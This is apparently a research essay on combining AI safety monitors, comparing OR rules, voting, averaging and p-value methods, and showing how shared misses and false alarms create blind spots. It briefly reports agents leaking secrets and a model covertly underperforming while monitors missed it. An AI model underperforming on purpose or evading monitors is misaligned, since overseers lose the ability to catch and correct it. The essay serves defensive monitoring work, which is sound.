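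The amount of recall lost to a stricter threshold varies a lot and has to be measured. Chang and colleagues counted a yes from each camera's model only if the model's probability exceeded a cut-off fitted to the number of cameras. The cut-off rose from 0.97 with four cameras to 0.9999 with 32. With 32 cameras, still combined by the OR rule, balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on present and on absent objects) was 94.8%, compared with 73.3% when each model simply output yes or no. Using the four-camera cut-off with 32 cameras lowered balanced accuracy by 10.2 points.

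Raghav's probe lost far more recall. At the threshold that flagged 5% of benign calls, it caught 82% of the calls in which the agent gave away the secret. Raghav then raised the threshold until about one in twenty of the sessions without a leak contained any flag, and the probe caught 21%. A model with a clear view of an object often gives it an almost certain score, so it still detects the object at a very strict threshold, whereas most of the calls that leaked the secret did not score far enough above the harmless ones.

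## What happens when monitors make the same errors

When monitors combined with an OR rule raise false alarms on the same harmless cases, most of those alarms are duplicates, so the combined false-positive rate stays near that of the monitor with the highest rate. But if the monitors miss the same harmful cases, each new one adds false alarms and catches nothing new. The best ensemble for an OR rule therefore consists of monitors that wrongly flag the same harmless cases but catch different harmful ones, which means the usual advice to pick monitors that disagree applies only to harmful cases.

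### The limits under any dependence

However the errors are related, neither of the union's rates can be lower than the highest among its members, and neither can exceed the sum of the members' rates, or 1:

max tᵢ ≤ recall ≤ min(1, Σtᵢ)

max fᵢ ≤ false-positive rate ≤ min(1, Σfᵢ)

Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds. For the five monitors in the running example, they allow the following extremes.

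| Harmful cases | Harmless cases | Hits | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five miss the same ones | No false alarms in common | 60 | 25,000 | 24 | 0.24% |
| Some monitor catches each one | No false alarms in common | 100 | 25,000 | 40 | 0.40% |
| Independent errors | Independent errors | 99 | 24,750 | 40 | 0.40% |
| All five miss the same ones | All false alarms in common | 60 | 5,000 | 120 | 1.19% |
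| Some monitor catches each one | All false alarms in common | 100 | 5,000 | 200 | 1.96% |

The same five monitors can therefore have a precision anywhere between 0.24% and 1.96%. A developer who knows only their individual error rates can't narrow this range.

If the monitors' errors are independent, the ensemble's false alarm rate is almost the sum of the individual rates, which is the maximum, and the ensemble catches nearly every harmful case. Neither figure can rise much if the errors overlap, but both can fall. Shared false alarms can noticeably reduce the false alarm rate, and shared misses can noticeably reduce recall.

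For two monitors there is an exact formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give it for two models that make errors at rates p₁ and p₂ on cases of the same true kind:

share on which both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between two monitors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the monitors err on exactly the same cases. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both monitors err on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent and on 5% if their errors overlap as much as possible. If these are false-positive rates, the OR rule's false-positive rate is 14.5% with independent errors and 10% with maximum overlap.

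For two of the monitors in the running example, a correlation of 0.4 between their misses and between their false alarms would lower the union's recall from 84% to 74% and its false-positive rate from 1.0% to 0.8%. The likelihood ratio would rise from 84 to 93, still below the 120 of either monitor alone.

By the earlier test for unique flags, adding a second monitor with the same error rates as the first raises precision above the single monitor's only if the second is more likely to repeat the first one's false alarms than its hits. In the running example, a second monitor with independent misses would repeat 60% of the first one's hits, so it would have to repeat more than 60% of its false alarms. That would be odd, because a case that both monitors flagged would be less likely to be real misbehaviour than a case picked at random from one monitor's flags.

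### Why the two kinds of overlap tend to come together

Monitors can make the same errors even when developers built them in completely different ways. Some harmful transcripts are subtle enough that most monitors miss them, and some harmless ones, such as legitimate security work, look suspicious to most monitors. The monitors then share both misses and false alarms.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 harmful transcripts are easy, and each monitor catches 95% of them, while the other 40 are subtle, and each monitor catches 7.5%. Suppose also that 1% of harmless transcripts look suspicious, and each monitor flags 45% of those and about 0.05% of the rest. Every monitor still has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. If the monitors' errors are independent within each of these groups, five monitors combined with an OR rule catch 73 harmful transcripts and raise about 12,000 false alarms.

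This ensemble raises half as many false alarms as the fully independent one, and its precision is 0.60% rather than 0.40% because the five monitors behave more like a single monitor. But it is worse for anyone who wanted the extra recall. It finds 13 more cases than a single monitor, while the independent ensemble finds 39 more. Each extra case brings about 540 extra false alarms, slightly more than the 507 under independence.

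### Why one correlation figure is not enough

Studies of model similarity often report a single correlation, calculated over all cases. For an OR rule, that number can be almost useless, because it mixes misses with false alarms in proportions that depend on the test set. The table shows four ways two monitors from the running example could overlap, and the correlation between their errors in each case, both on a test set that is half harmful and on real traffic with 0.01% prevalence.

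| Misses | False alarms | Correlation, balanced set | Correlation, real traffic | Union's recall | Union's false-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1.00 | 1.00 | 60% | 0.5% | 120 |
| Same | Different | 0.98 | 0.00 | 60% | 1.0% | 60 |
| Different | Same | −0.24 | 0.99 | 100% | 0.5% | 200 |
| Different | Different | −0.25 | −0.01 | 100% | 1.0% | 100 |

On the balanced set, 99% of each monitor's errors are misses, so the correlation barely reflects false alarms. The correlations in the first two rows differ by only 0.02, although one pair raises twice as many false alarms as the other. On real traffic, 99% of the errors are false alarms, so the correlation barely reflects misses. It can be near zero whether the second monitor catches all of the harmful cases the first one missed or none of them.

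The remedy for two monitors is to measure the correlation between their errors separately on harmful and harmless cases. With three or more, this isn't enough. Recall under an OR rule is 1 minus the rate at which all the monitors miss a harmful case together, and Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all of them are wrong together.

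Sets of monitors with the same individual miss rates and pairwise correlations can have different recall when combined with an OR rule. For example, three monitors might each miss half of the harmful cases, with any two both missing a quarter, so that every pair's misses are independent. At least two patterns of misses across four equal groups of harmful cases fit these rates. In the first, all three monitors miss one group, and a different one misses each of the other three groups, so the combined recall is 75%. In the second, all three monitors catch one group, and a different pair misses each of the other three groups, so the combined recall is 100%.

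Chen also found that all 67 models in the pool were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, but the whole 95% interval for the true rate, 3.0% to 8.1%, is above the prediction. The gap was absent for pairs of models and grew as Chen added more, so pairwise figures are least reliable for the largest ensembles.

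A third problem is that agreement between monitors partly reflects skill, since two good monitors agree on the harmful cases that both catch. Across 24 open-weight monitors, *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that average agreement barely predicted how much an ensemble improved on its best member, because the two components of agreement had opposite effects on that improvement.

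### Language models tend to err together

Large studies have found that language models share far more errors than they would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random guessing among the wrong options would have produced 13% and 33% agreement, respectively. A third test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, also showed strongly correlated errors.

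Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim, Garg and colleagues accounted for company and the other features they measured.

Their measure doesn't translate directly to monitors. It only covers questions that both models got wrong and leaves out how often that happens, which determines the union's recall. A monitor that only flags or passes a case also has just one way to be wrong, so two monitors that are both wrong about a case always agree. The result is good evidence that models have common causes of error, but developers can't use it to estimate how many harmful cases two monitors will both miss.

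Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts what independent models of the same accuracy would show, and divides by the most that could remain:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement uses the probability that each model gives to every answer, so two models with nearly the same probabilities count as similar even if their top answers differ. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

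In the same study, AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Nine models marked the free-text answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. After accounting for the judged model's accuracy, the correlations between mark and similarity ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Monitors that resemble the model they watch may all accept the same mistakes from it. However, Goel and colleagues note that they did not establish what causes the association between similarity and higher marks.

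Both 2025 studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by luck. Chen tested models on the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without the answer options. At least one model got each question right with the options, but every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 without them. Multiple-choice tests can therefore understate how often all the models in an ensemble fail on the same question.

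Newer work with models as judges has found the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. With an average correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, Kohli estimated the number of independent votes in the panel as:

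9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

By design, the sample included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. The estimate of 2.2 describes the value of a panel whose members vote, so it can't be used in the formulas for an OR rule. The correlation also varied with the true answer, from about 0.34 on neutral pairs of sentences to 0.48 on contradictions, and a single average doesn't show this difference.

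### Does a different developer help?

Using monitors from different companies seems to reduce shared misses only a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online products, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel the difference was smaller, about 0.44 against 0.39, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

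Monitors with less correlated errors can still share nearly as many errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes that read each model's internal activity. Accepting a false claim corresponds to a monitor missing misbehaviour. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

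The formula for two models explains why. If each errs on 20% of false claims, they would both err on 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared errors by 1.6 percentage points, and using a slightly less accurate second model can easily cancel that gain. Across all pairs, the less accurate probe caught only about 40% of the better one's errors. With independent errors and error rates near 20%, it would have caught about 80%.

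The test closest to real monitoring is in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which used 560 actions that AI agents proposed and monitors should have blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% were missed by both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Combining the two with an OR rule therefore gave a recall of 94.8%, rather than the expected 98.9%. Both models came from the same company, but the misses of models from different companies overlapped about as much.

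Pairing one of the models with a set of fixed rules worked better than pairing the two models. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than either model, but only 1.3% were missed by both the rules and the model, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Replacing the second model with a less accurate monitor thus cut the union's misses by three quarters, plausibly because the rules match patterns in the text and use no model output. However, 1.3% is only seven actions, and on a separate collection where every monitor missed most cases, the overlap in misses with the rules was about halfway between full overlap and the level expected under independence.

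Yang could not settle how much of the overlap between models came from some actions being harder to recognise. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how the calculation scored difficulty. This matters because a developer can replace a monitor that has a weakness particular to it but can't remove hard cases from the traffic.

Sometimes all the monitors miss the same case because what they read lacks the information needed to detect it. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that nine language-model monitors fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of what was detectable, with no sign that more capable models did better, and attributes the shortfall mainly to missing information. A tenth monitor reading the same record would still lack that information. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models. This may be another shared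 blind spot, but a high miss rate doesn't show whether the monitors missed the same cases.

### False alarms have had less attention

Most of this research concerns shared misses or wrong answers in general. Shared false alarms matter at least as much for precision when misbehaviour is rare, but there is less evidence about them. The vision models in the 32-camera experiment shared many false alarms, and Kohli's judges seem to have done so too. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, about half of the wrong verdicts were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all the items were contradictions. If "contradiction" is treated as a flag, these verdicts are false alarms on the same items.

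Published error rates usually don't show whether monitors make the same errors. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested five language models on computer logs. In one task, the models looked for signs of an intruder moving from machine to machine, and the logs contained 19 instances. The models found 3, 7, 1, 1 and 6 of them and made 12, 30, 15, 3 and 33 false reports.

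By the limits above, the union of all five models' reports would find between 7 and 18 instances and include between 33 and 93 false reports. Its precision on this test could be anywhere from 7% to 35%, compared with 25% for the best single model. Only a comparison of the individual reports would show whether the OR rule is a clear improvement or a clear mistake.

### Monitors that read different kinds of evidence

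The result with fixed rules suggests that monitors share fewer errors when they use different evidence. Madani, Georg and Ross (2013) studied this idea in *On using nearly-independent feature families for high precision and confidence*, with classifiers that recognised which of 30 video games an online video showed. One classifier used the images and another used the sound. A game that looks like another doesn't necessarily sound like it, so the two classifiers may make different mistakes, though they could still make the same one.

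They derived a limit on how often both classifiers are wrong when both say yes. Let P₁ and P₂ be the two precisions. If false positives are independent and the classifiers say yes together at least as often as chance would predict, then:

share of joint flags that are false ≤ (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) / (1 − π)

Two classifiers that are each wrong in 10% of their flags would be wrong in about 1% of the cases they both flag when the target is rare. Madani and colleagues combined two classifiers' confidence by multiplying their error probabilities in this way, which raised the share of videos they could identify at 99% precision from 13% with images alone to 33%. They call this combination "NoisyOR", but it differs from the OR rule because its gain in precision comes from requiring evidence from both classifiers.

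The limit is also of little use when each monitor has low precision. The two monitors in the running example each have a precision of 1.19%, so the limit guarantees only that at most 97.7% of their joint flags are false. Under independence the share would be 41%, since the monitors would jointly flag 36 harmful transcripts and 25 harmless ones.

Strict independence was rare even in the video data, and Madani and colleagues could reject it statistically for many of the games. The image and sound classifiers made joint false positives about twice as often as independent classifiers would. Two classifiers that both used text made them about 100 times as often, so they were much less useful for confirming each other's flags.

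For an OR rule, the ranking on false alarms reverses, because the union has fewer false alarms when the monitors share more of them. If two monitors each have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, an overlap twice as large as chance gives the union a rate of 0.995%, almost the full sum of 1%. An overlap 100 times as large as chance lowers it to 0.75%. A monitor that reads a different kind of evidence may find harmful cases that the others miss, as the fixed rules did, but its false alarms are also likely to be new ones. It therefore needs a very low false-positive rate to avoid reducing the union's precision.

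## When another way of combining monitors does better

If several monitors can all detect the same misbehaviour, averaging their scores or requiring two or more flags usually catches more of it than the OR rule at the same number of false alarms. The OR rule does better when only one monitor can detect a given event. When a miss would be harmful enough, a lone flag can be worth reviewing even if it is almost certainly false.

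### Ranking cases by likelihood ratio

Suppose a developer is willing to flag a certain share of harmless cases. The developer can flag the cases with the highest likelihood ratio first and work down the ranking until the false-positive rate reaches that share. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no other rule that uses the same information has a higher recall at that false-positive rate.

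To see why, take one possible result, such as "monitors 1 and 4 flag and the others don't". This pattern of votes covers a share u of all misbehaviour and v of all harmless cases. Flagging every case with the pattern adds u to recall and uses v of the false-alarm budget, so u/v is the recall gained per unit of budget. If a rule flags a pattern with a low ratio while passing one with a higher ratio, shifting some of the budget to the better pattern raises recall without adding false alarms. A rule that can't be improved this way follows the ranking.

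*Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar, 2007) applies the lemma to sets of yes-or-no classifiers to find the highest ROC curve (recall plotted against the false-positive rate) that any combination can reach. Five monitors can produce 32 patterns of votes, and a rule may flag any selection of these, so there are more than four billion possible rules. After ranking the patterns by likelihood ratio, a developer needs to consider at most 33 rules: flag nothing, flag the top pattern, flag the top two, and so on.

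They also proved that the OR and AND rules are always on the best curve if the classifiers' errors are independent and each classifier is better than chance. Under those conditions, the cases with no votes are the least suspicious, and they are the only ones the OR rule passes. So no other way of combining the votes of the five monitors in the running example can catch more misbehaviour while flagging 2.5% of harmless transcripts. The proof doesn't settle whether a developer should want to flag that many.

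### Weighting each monitor's vote

The answer depends on prevalence and costs. Suppose that reviewing a case costs 1 unit and always reveals any misbehaviour, and that missing a real case costs M units. If the probability that a case is real is p, leaving it unreviewed costs pM on average, so a review is worthwhile when p is greater than 1/M. In terms of odds, the condition is:

π/(1 − π) × likelihood ratio of the votes > 1/(M − 1)

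Under independence, the likelihood ratio of a pattern of votes is a product with one factor per monitor. A monitor that flags contributes tᵢ/fᵢ, and one that doesn't contributes (1 − tᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ), which is below 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

score = Σ log(tᵢ/fᵢ) over monitors that flag + Σ log((1 − tᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ)) over monitors that don't

The rule flags a case if this score exceeds the logarithm of (1 − π) / (π(M − 1)). Engineers call it the Chair–Varshney rule. *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) derived it for networks of sensors such as radars. The monitors' error rates determine the weights, while prevalence and costs affect only the threshold.

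A flag from a monitor with few false alarms is stronger evidence of misbehaviour. Suppose one of the five monitors in the running example is replaced by a fixed rule that catches 30% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 20,000. If only the fixed rule flags a transcript, the likelihood ratio is 157. If only one of the four original monitors flags it, the ratio is 5.5, and if two of them do and the fixed rule doesn't, it is about 1,600. At the usual prevalence of 1 in 10,000, and if a miss is as bad as 500 reviews, the best policy is to review a transcript when the fixed rule or at least two of the other four monitors flag it. Neither the OR rule nor a simple count of votes gives this policy.

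If all the monitors are equally good, their votes have equal weight and the best rule is a k-of-n rule, which raises an alarm when at least k of the n monitors flag (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997, *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*). OR is the rule with k = 1, and AND is the rule with k = n.

Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) state in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that the Chair–Varshney rule is optimal provided that the votes are conditionally independent and their error rates are known. Even then, it is optimal only among rules that use the votes alone, and a rule that uses the underlying scores may do better. Having to know the error rates is a serious practical obstacle, which *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* tries to avoid by estimating each detector's rates from the combined verdicts. That is risky for AI monitors, since the estimates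 would inherit any blind spot that the whole ensemble shares. Counting votes is cruder but works without knowing how good each detector is, as *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) points out.

### How many votes to require

The table groups the running example's million transcripts, 100 of which are harmful, by how many votes they get from the five independent monitors.

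| Votes | Likelihood ratio | Harmful transcripts | Harmless transcripts | Worth reviewing if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 975,151 | 952,000 reviews |
| 1 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 24,501 | 3,200 reviews |
| 2 | 936 | 23.0 | 246 | 12 reviews |
| 3 | 279,000 | 34.6 | 1.2 | 1.04 reviews |
| 4 or 5 | at least 83 million | 33.7 | 0.003 | 1.00 reviews |

Each extra vote multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 300, because it replaces a factor of 0.4 with one of 120. A second vote therefore changes the decision for almost any plausible weighting of misses against reviews. A transcript with one vote merits review only if a miss is more than about 3,200 times as bad as a review, but a transcript with two votes merits review if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad.

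The 2-of-5 rule catches 91 of the 100 harmful transcripts and raises about 250 false alarms, so its precision is 27%. The OR rule catches 99 and raises 24,750 false alarms. One monitor alone catches 60 and raises 5,000, so the 2-of-5 rule is better on both counts. The 3-of-5 rule raises about one false alarm but catches 68.

As misbehaviour becomes rarer, the best rule moves from OR towards AND, provided costs stay the same. If a miss costs 1,000 reviews, the same five monitors call for these rules:

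| Prevalence | Transcripts worth reviewing |
|---|---|
| Above 8.7% | All of them |
| 1 in 3,100 to 8.7% | One vote or more (OR) |
| 1 in 940,000 to 1 in 3,100 | Two votes or more |
| 1 in 280 million to 1 in 940,000 | Three votes or more |

The ranges are wide because each extra vote is strong evidence, so a developer needs only a rough estimate of the prevalence to choose k sensibly. With independent monitors this good, the AND rule would make sense only for events so rare that no company would ever see one.

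Rare misbehaviour is often worse than common misbehaviour, though, so the loss from a miss (M) can rise as prevalence (π) falls. When M is large, the decision depends almost entirely on πM, the average loss per transcript if nobody reviews anything. In this example, the OR rule is best when πM is between about 0.32 and 95, and reviewing everything is better above that range. If one kind of sabotage is a hundred times rarer than another but a hundred times more harmful, the same rule suits both, so low prevalence alone is not a reason to reject the OR rule.

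### How shared errors change the value of a second vote

The large gain from 2-of-5 voting depends on the monitors making independent errors. Most of it disappears in the earlier example, where all the monitors tend to miss the same subtle harmful transcripts and flag the same suspicious-looking harmless ones. The 2-of-5 rule then catches 62 harmful transcripts, only two more than a single monitor. It also raises about 7,400 false alarms, which is more than a single monitor raises and 30 times as many as when errors are independent, so the rule is hardly worth using.

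In this example, more votes don't always make misbehaviour more likely. The likelihood ratio is 24 for one vote, falls to about 5 for two or three, and rises to 108 for four and 2,500 for five. Two or three votes are typical of a harmless transcript that looks suspicious, whereas a single vote more often comes from a monitor that happened to catch a subtle harmful one. If missing a harmful transcript is as bad as doing 1,000 reviews, the best policy is to review transcripts with one, four or five votes and skip those with two or three. The numbers are invented, but they show that a second flag can make a transcript less suspicious. A developer would need a lot of evidence before adopting such an odd rule.

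Barreno and colleagues give two small examples of the same kind. In one, a flag from the better of two classifiers has a likelihood ratio of 3.75 if the other does not flag and 3.25 if it does, so a second flag slightly weakens the evidence. In the other, the two classifiers usually agree on real cases and disagree on the rest. The likelihood ratio is 5 when both flag, 2 when neither does, and below 1 when only one does. The OR rule would flag the cases with only one flag, which is evidence against a real case, as well as those with two.

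No rule that adds up positive weights for the votes can express these patterns. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends the Chair–Varshney rule to correlated votes, but using the extension requires knowing the correlations among pairs, triples and larger groups of monitors. The method of Barreno and colleagues is more direct, because it measures how often each pattern occurs in labelled data and doesn't assume independence.

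This method is hard to use because it needs so much data. The number of patterns doubles with every monitor, and some patterns never occur in a test set. Barreno and colleagues first tried adding one to every count, a standard way of handling zeros, but found that treating zeros as special cases always worked better. With AI monitors, data is scarcest for patterns that are rare among harmless transcripts. A pattern that never appears in 10,000 harmless test transcripts could still cause dozens of false alarms in a million harmless transcripts, and its likelihood ratio could be very high or quite ordinary.

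### When a majority is too many

Requiring a majority of the votes is a common choice, but there is no particular reason to prefer it when misbehaviour is rare. Zhu (2018), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, studied majority votes as the number of classifiers grows. When the two classes are equally common, voting reduces errors only if average recall is at least 50% and the average false-positive rate is at most 50%, so it is not enough for each classifier to be better than chance.

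If the average monitor catches fewer than half of the real cases, the typical real case gets votes from fewer than half of the monitors. Adding monitors then makes a majority less likely, and in the limit the ensemble flags nothing. For example, if independent monitors each have a recall of 40%, a majority vote among five catches 32% of misbehaviour, and a majority vote among 15 catches only 21%.

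The problem is the number of votes required, not the monitors. If each of the 15 monitors has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, requiring three votes catches 97% of misbehaviour and flags about 0.005% of harmless cases. The threshold has to lie between the number of votes a harmless case typically gets and the number a case of misbehaviour typically gets. When monitors raise few false alarms, harmless cases typically get close to zero votes, so the threshold can be low.

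Zhu compares overall error rates, and in the formula for unequal classes, a majority vote that flags nothing can still count as an improvement. When misbehaviour is rare, a developer who picked the rule with the fewest errors would therefore end up with no monitoring. Zhu's limits also require the total correlation between classifiers to stay bounded. They do not hold if every pair is equally correlated, which Zhu considers more realistic for many ensembles.

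### OR against averaging at the same number of false alarms

Averaging monitors' scores keeps information that voting discards. In a vote, a score just below a monitor's threshold counts the same as a very low score. A comparison between averaging and the OR rule is only fair if both have the same total false-positive rate.

Suppose five independent monitors have scores for harmless cases that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Misbehaviour raises the mean score but doesn't change the standard deviation. The total false-positive rate is set at 0.1%.

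To keep false alarms to 0.1% under the OR rule, the developer can let each of the five monitors flag only about 0.02% of harmless cases, which puts the threshold at 3.54. Suppose first that misbehaviour raises every monitor's score by 2. Each monitor then catches 6.2% of cases, and the five together catch 27%. If the developer averages the scores instead, much of the random variation cancels out, and the standard deviation falls to 1/√5, or 0.45. A threshold of 1.38 then keeps false alarms to 0.1%. Cases of misbehaviour have an average score of 2, so averaging catches 92%.

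Now suppose that the event raises only one monitor's score, by 5. Under the OR rule, that monitor passes its threshold of 3.54 in 93% of cases. Averaging spreads the rise over five monitors, so the mean increases by only 1. This is below the mean's threshold of 1.38, and recall is 20%.

The table adds voting rules, with the monitors' thresholds reset each time so that the total false-positive rate stays at 0.1%.

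| Rule | Recall if all five see the event, at 2 standard deviations | Recall if only one sees it, at 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 27% | 93% |
| 2-of-5 | 62% | 4% |
| 3-of-5 | 73% | 1% |
| AND | 62% | 0.4% |
| Averaging | 92% | 20% |

When all five monitors see the event, even the AND rule catches more than twice as much as OR. Under the AND rule, each monitor can flag a quarter of all harmless cases, because five independent monitors will almost never all flag the same one. Averaging the scores beats the best voting rule by nearly 20 percentage points in this example, a gap that comes from reducing scores to votes.

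Voting doesn't help when only one monitor can detect the event, because the others can't tell the case from a harmless one and would supply a second flag only by luck. This is a serious limitation of the 2-of-5 rule recommended in the running example, where every monitor had the same 60% chance of catching every harmful transcript. If an ensemble includes a specialist monitor, such as one for leaked passwords, requiring a second flag would make that monitor nearly useless.

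Real events will often fall somewhere in between. If misbehaviour raises the score of each monitor that sees it by 3, the change from one rule to the other happens between two and three monitors:

| Monitors that see the event | Recall with OR | Recall with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 4% |
| 2 | 50% | 34% |
| 3 | 65% | 83% |
| 4 | 75% | 99% |
| 5 | 83% | over 99.9% |

Averaging also depends on independence, because it cancels out much less of the random variation when the monitors' scores are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.4, the threshold of 1.38 would flag 2.8% of harmless cases, 28 times the budget. Raising the threshold to bring that rate back to 0.1% lowers recall from 92% to 38% in the example where all five monitors see the event. Averaging is still the best available rule in that case, since a single monitor would catch only 14%, but a developer who assumed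 independence would greatly underestimate both the false alarm rate and the miss rate.

### Tippett's and Fisher's methods

Since the 1930s, statisticians have studied this choice as the problem of combining p-values from several tests. For a monitor, the p-value of a case is the share of harmless cases that score at least as high. A low p-value means the score would be unusual for a harmless case.

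Tippett's method looks only at the smallest p-value, which makes it an OR rule with the same permitted false-positive rate for every monitor. *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) gives the cut-off c that makes the total false-alarm rate equal to α when the tests are independent:

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ = α

With five monitors and a total of 0.1%, c is the 0.02% used above. If the monitors tend to give their most extreme scores to the same harmless cases, the actual total is lower than α, so Tippett's method stays within the false-alarm budget but leaves some of it unused. The counterpart of a k-of-n rule is Wilkinson's method, which uses the k-th smallest p-value. *Combined P-value Functions for Compatible Effect Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2025) describes Tippett's method as the simplest case of Wilkinson's.

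The averaging rule in the example matches Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value to a normal score and adds the scores. Fisher's method multiplies the p-values, so either one tiny p-value or several moderately small ones can make the product very small. In the example with a total false-positive rate of 0.1%, Fisher's method catches about 88% of events that raise all five monitors' scores by 2 standard deviations, and about 80% of events that raise one monitor's score by 5. In each case it does slightly worse than the better of the OR and averaging rules and far better than the other, so a developer who doesn't know how many monitors will respond to an event could reasonably choose it.

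Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, used the Neyman–Pearson lemma to work out when each method is the best one possible. Stouffer's method is best when the scores are normal and every score shifts by the same amount. This follows directly in the example, where the likelihood ratio of five scores x₁ to x₅ is:

e^(2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) − 10)

Only the sum of the scores matters, so ranking cases by their average is the same as ranking them by likelihood ratio.

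Heard and Rubin-Delanchy conclude that Tippett's method "seems very difficult to justify in practice". It is exactly optimal only under the strange condition that every other p-value is random but larger than the smallest one. In one of their simulations, where the data were smaller than expected and every test carried a weak signal, the method barely detected anything.

Their objection is weaker when only one monitor can see an event and we don't know which one. If each of the five is equally likely to be that monitor, the likelihood ratio is the average of e^(5xᵢ − 12.5) over the monitors. The exponential grows so fast that the highest score usually accounts for nearly all of this average. Ranking cases by their highest score is therefore almost as good as the optimal rule. *TFisher Tests* (2018) studies a large family of methods for combining p-values and reaches the same general conclusion,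 that the smallest p-values deserve more weight when signals are few and strong, and a flatter weighting is better when they are many and weak.

Averaging is therefore the natural starting point for an ensemble of general-purpose language models that read the same transcript. Narrow monitors for separate kinds of misbehaviour suit an OR rule with strict thresholds. A developer who has both can average the general monitors' scores, then combine that average with the narrow monitors under an OR rule, dividing the false-alarm budget between them.

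### One overconfident monitor can take over the ensemble

The comparison so far assumed that all the monitors' scores are on the same scale. If they aren't, a rule that flags a case when the highest score passes a common threshold can follow a single monitor. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) reports two experiments in which this seems to have happened.

In one experiment, three systems checked people's identity from a frontal photograph, a profile and a voice recording. The table shows the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

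| System or rule | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Frontal face alone | 12.2% |
| Profile alone | 8.5% |
| Voice alone | 1.4% |
| Highest score | 12.2% |
| Median score | 1.2% |
| Sum of scores | 0.7% |

Taking the highest score was no better than using the worst system alone, while adding the scores gave half the error rate of the best system alone. The test had only 37 people, so the difference between the median and the sum means little, but the gap between the highest score and the sum is large.

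In the other experiment, four classifiers recognised handwritten digits. Each was right on 90.85% to 94.77% of 2,213 test images. The sum rule was right on 98.05%, and the rule that followed the highest probability was right on 93.93%, the same as one of the four, a Gaussian classifier. Kittler and colleagues printed the probabilities for 20 images that the best classifier got wrong and the sum rule corrected. For 16 of them, the Gaussian classifier gave the correct digit a probability of 1.00. A classifier that is nearly always certain will nearly always have the highest probability, so the highest-probability rule probably just repeated the Gaussian classifier's answers.

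They explain the sum rule's success by analysing how errors in the probabilities affect the result. Adding probabilities dampens these errors, while multiplying them amplifies the errors in small probabilities. When probabilities are multiplied, a single zero can also rule out the correct answer. The analysis covers only sums and products, so the evidence against taking the highest score comes from the experiments.

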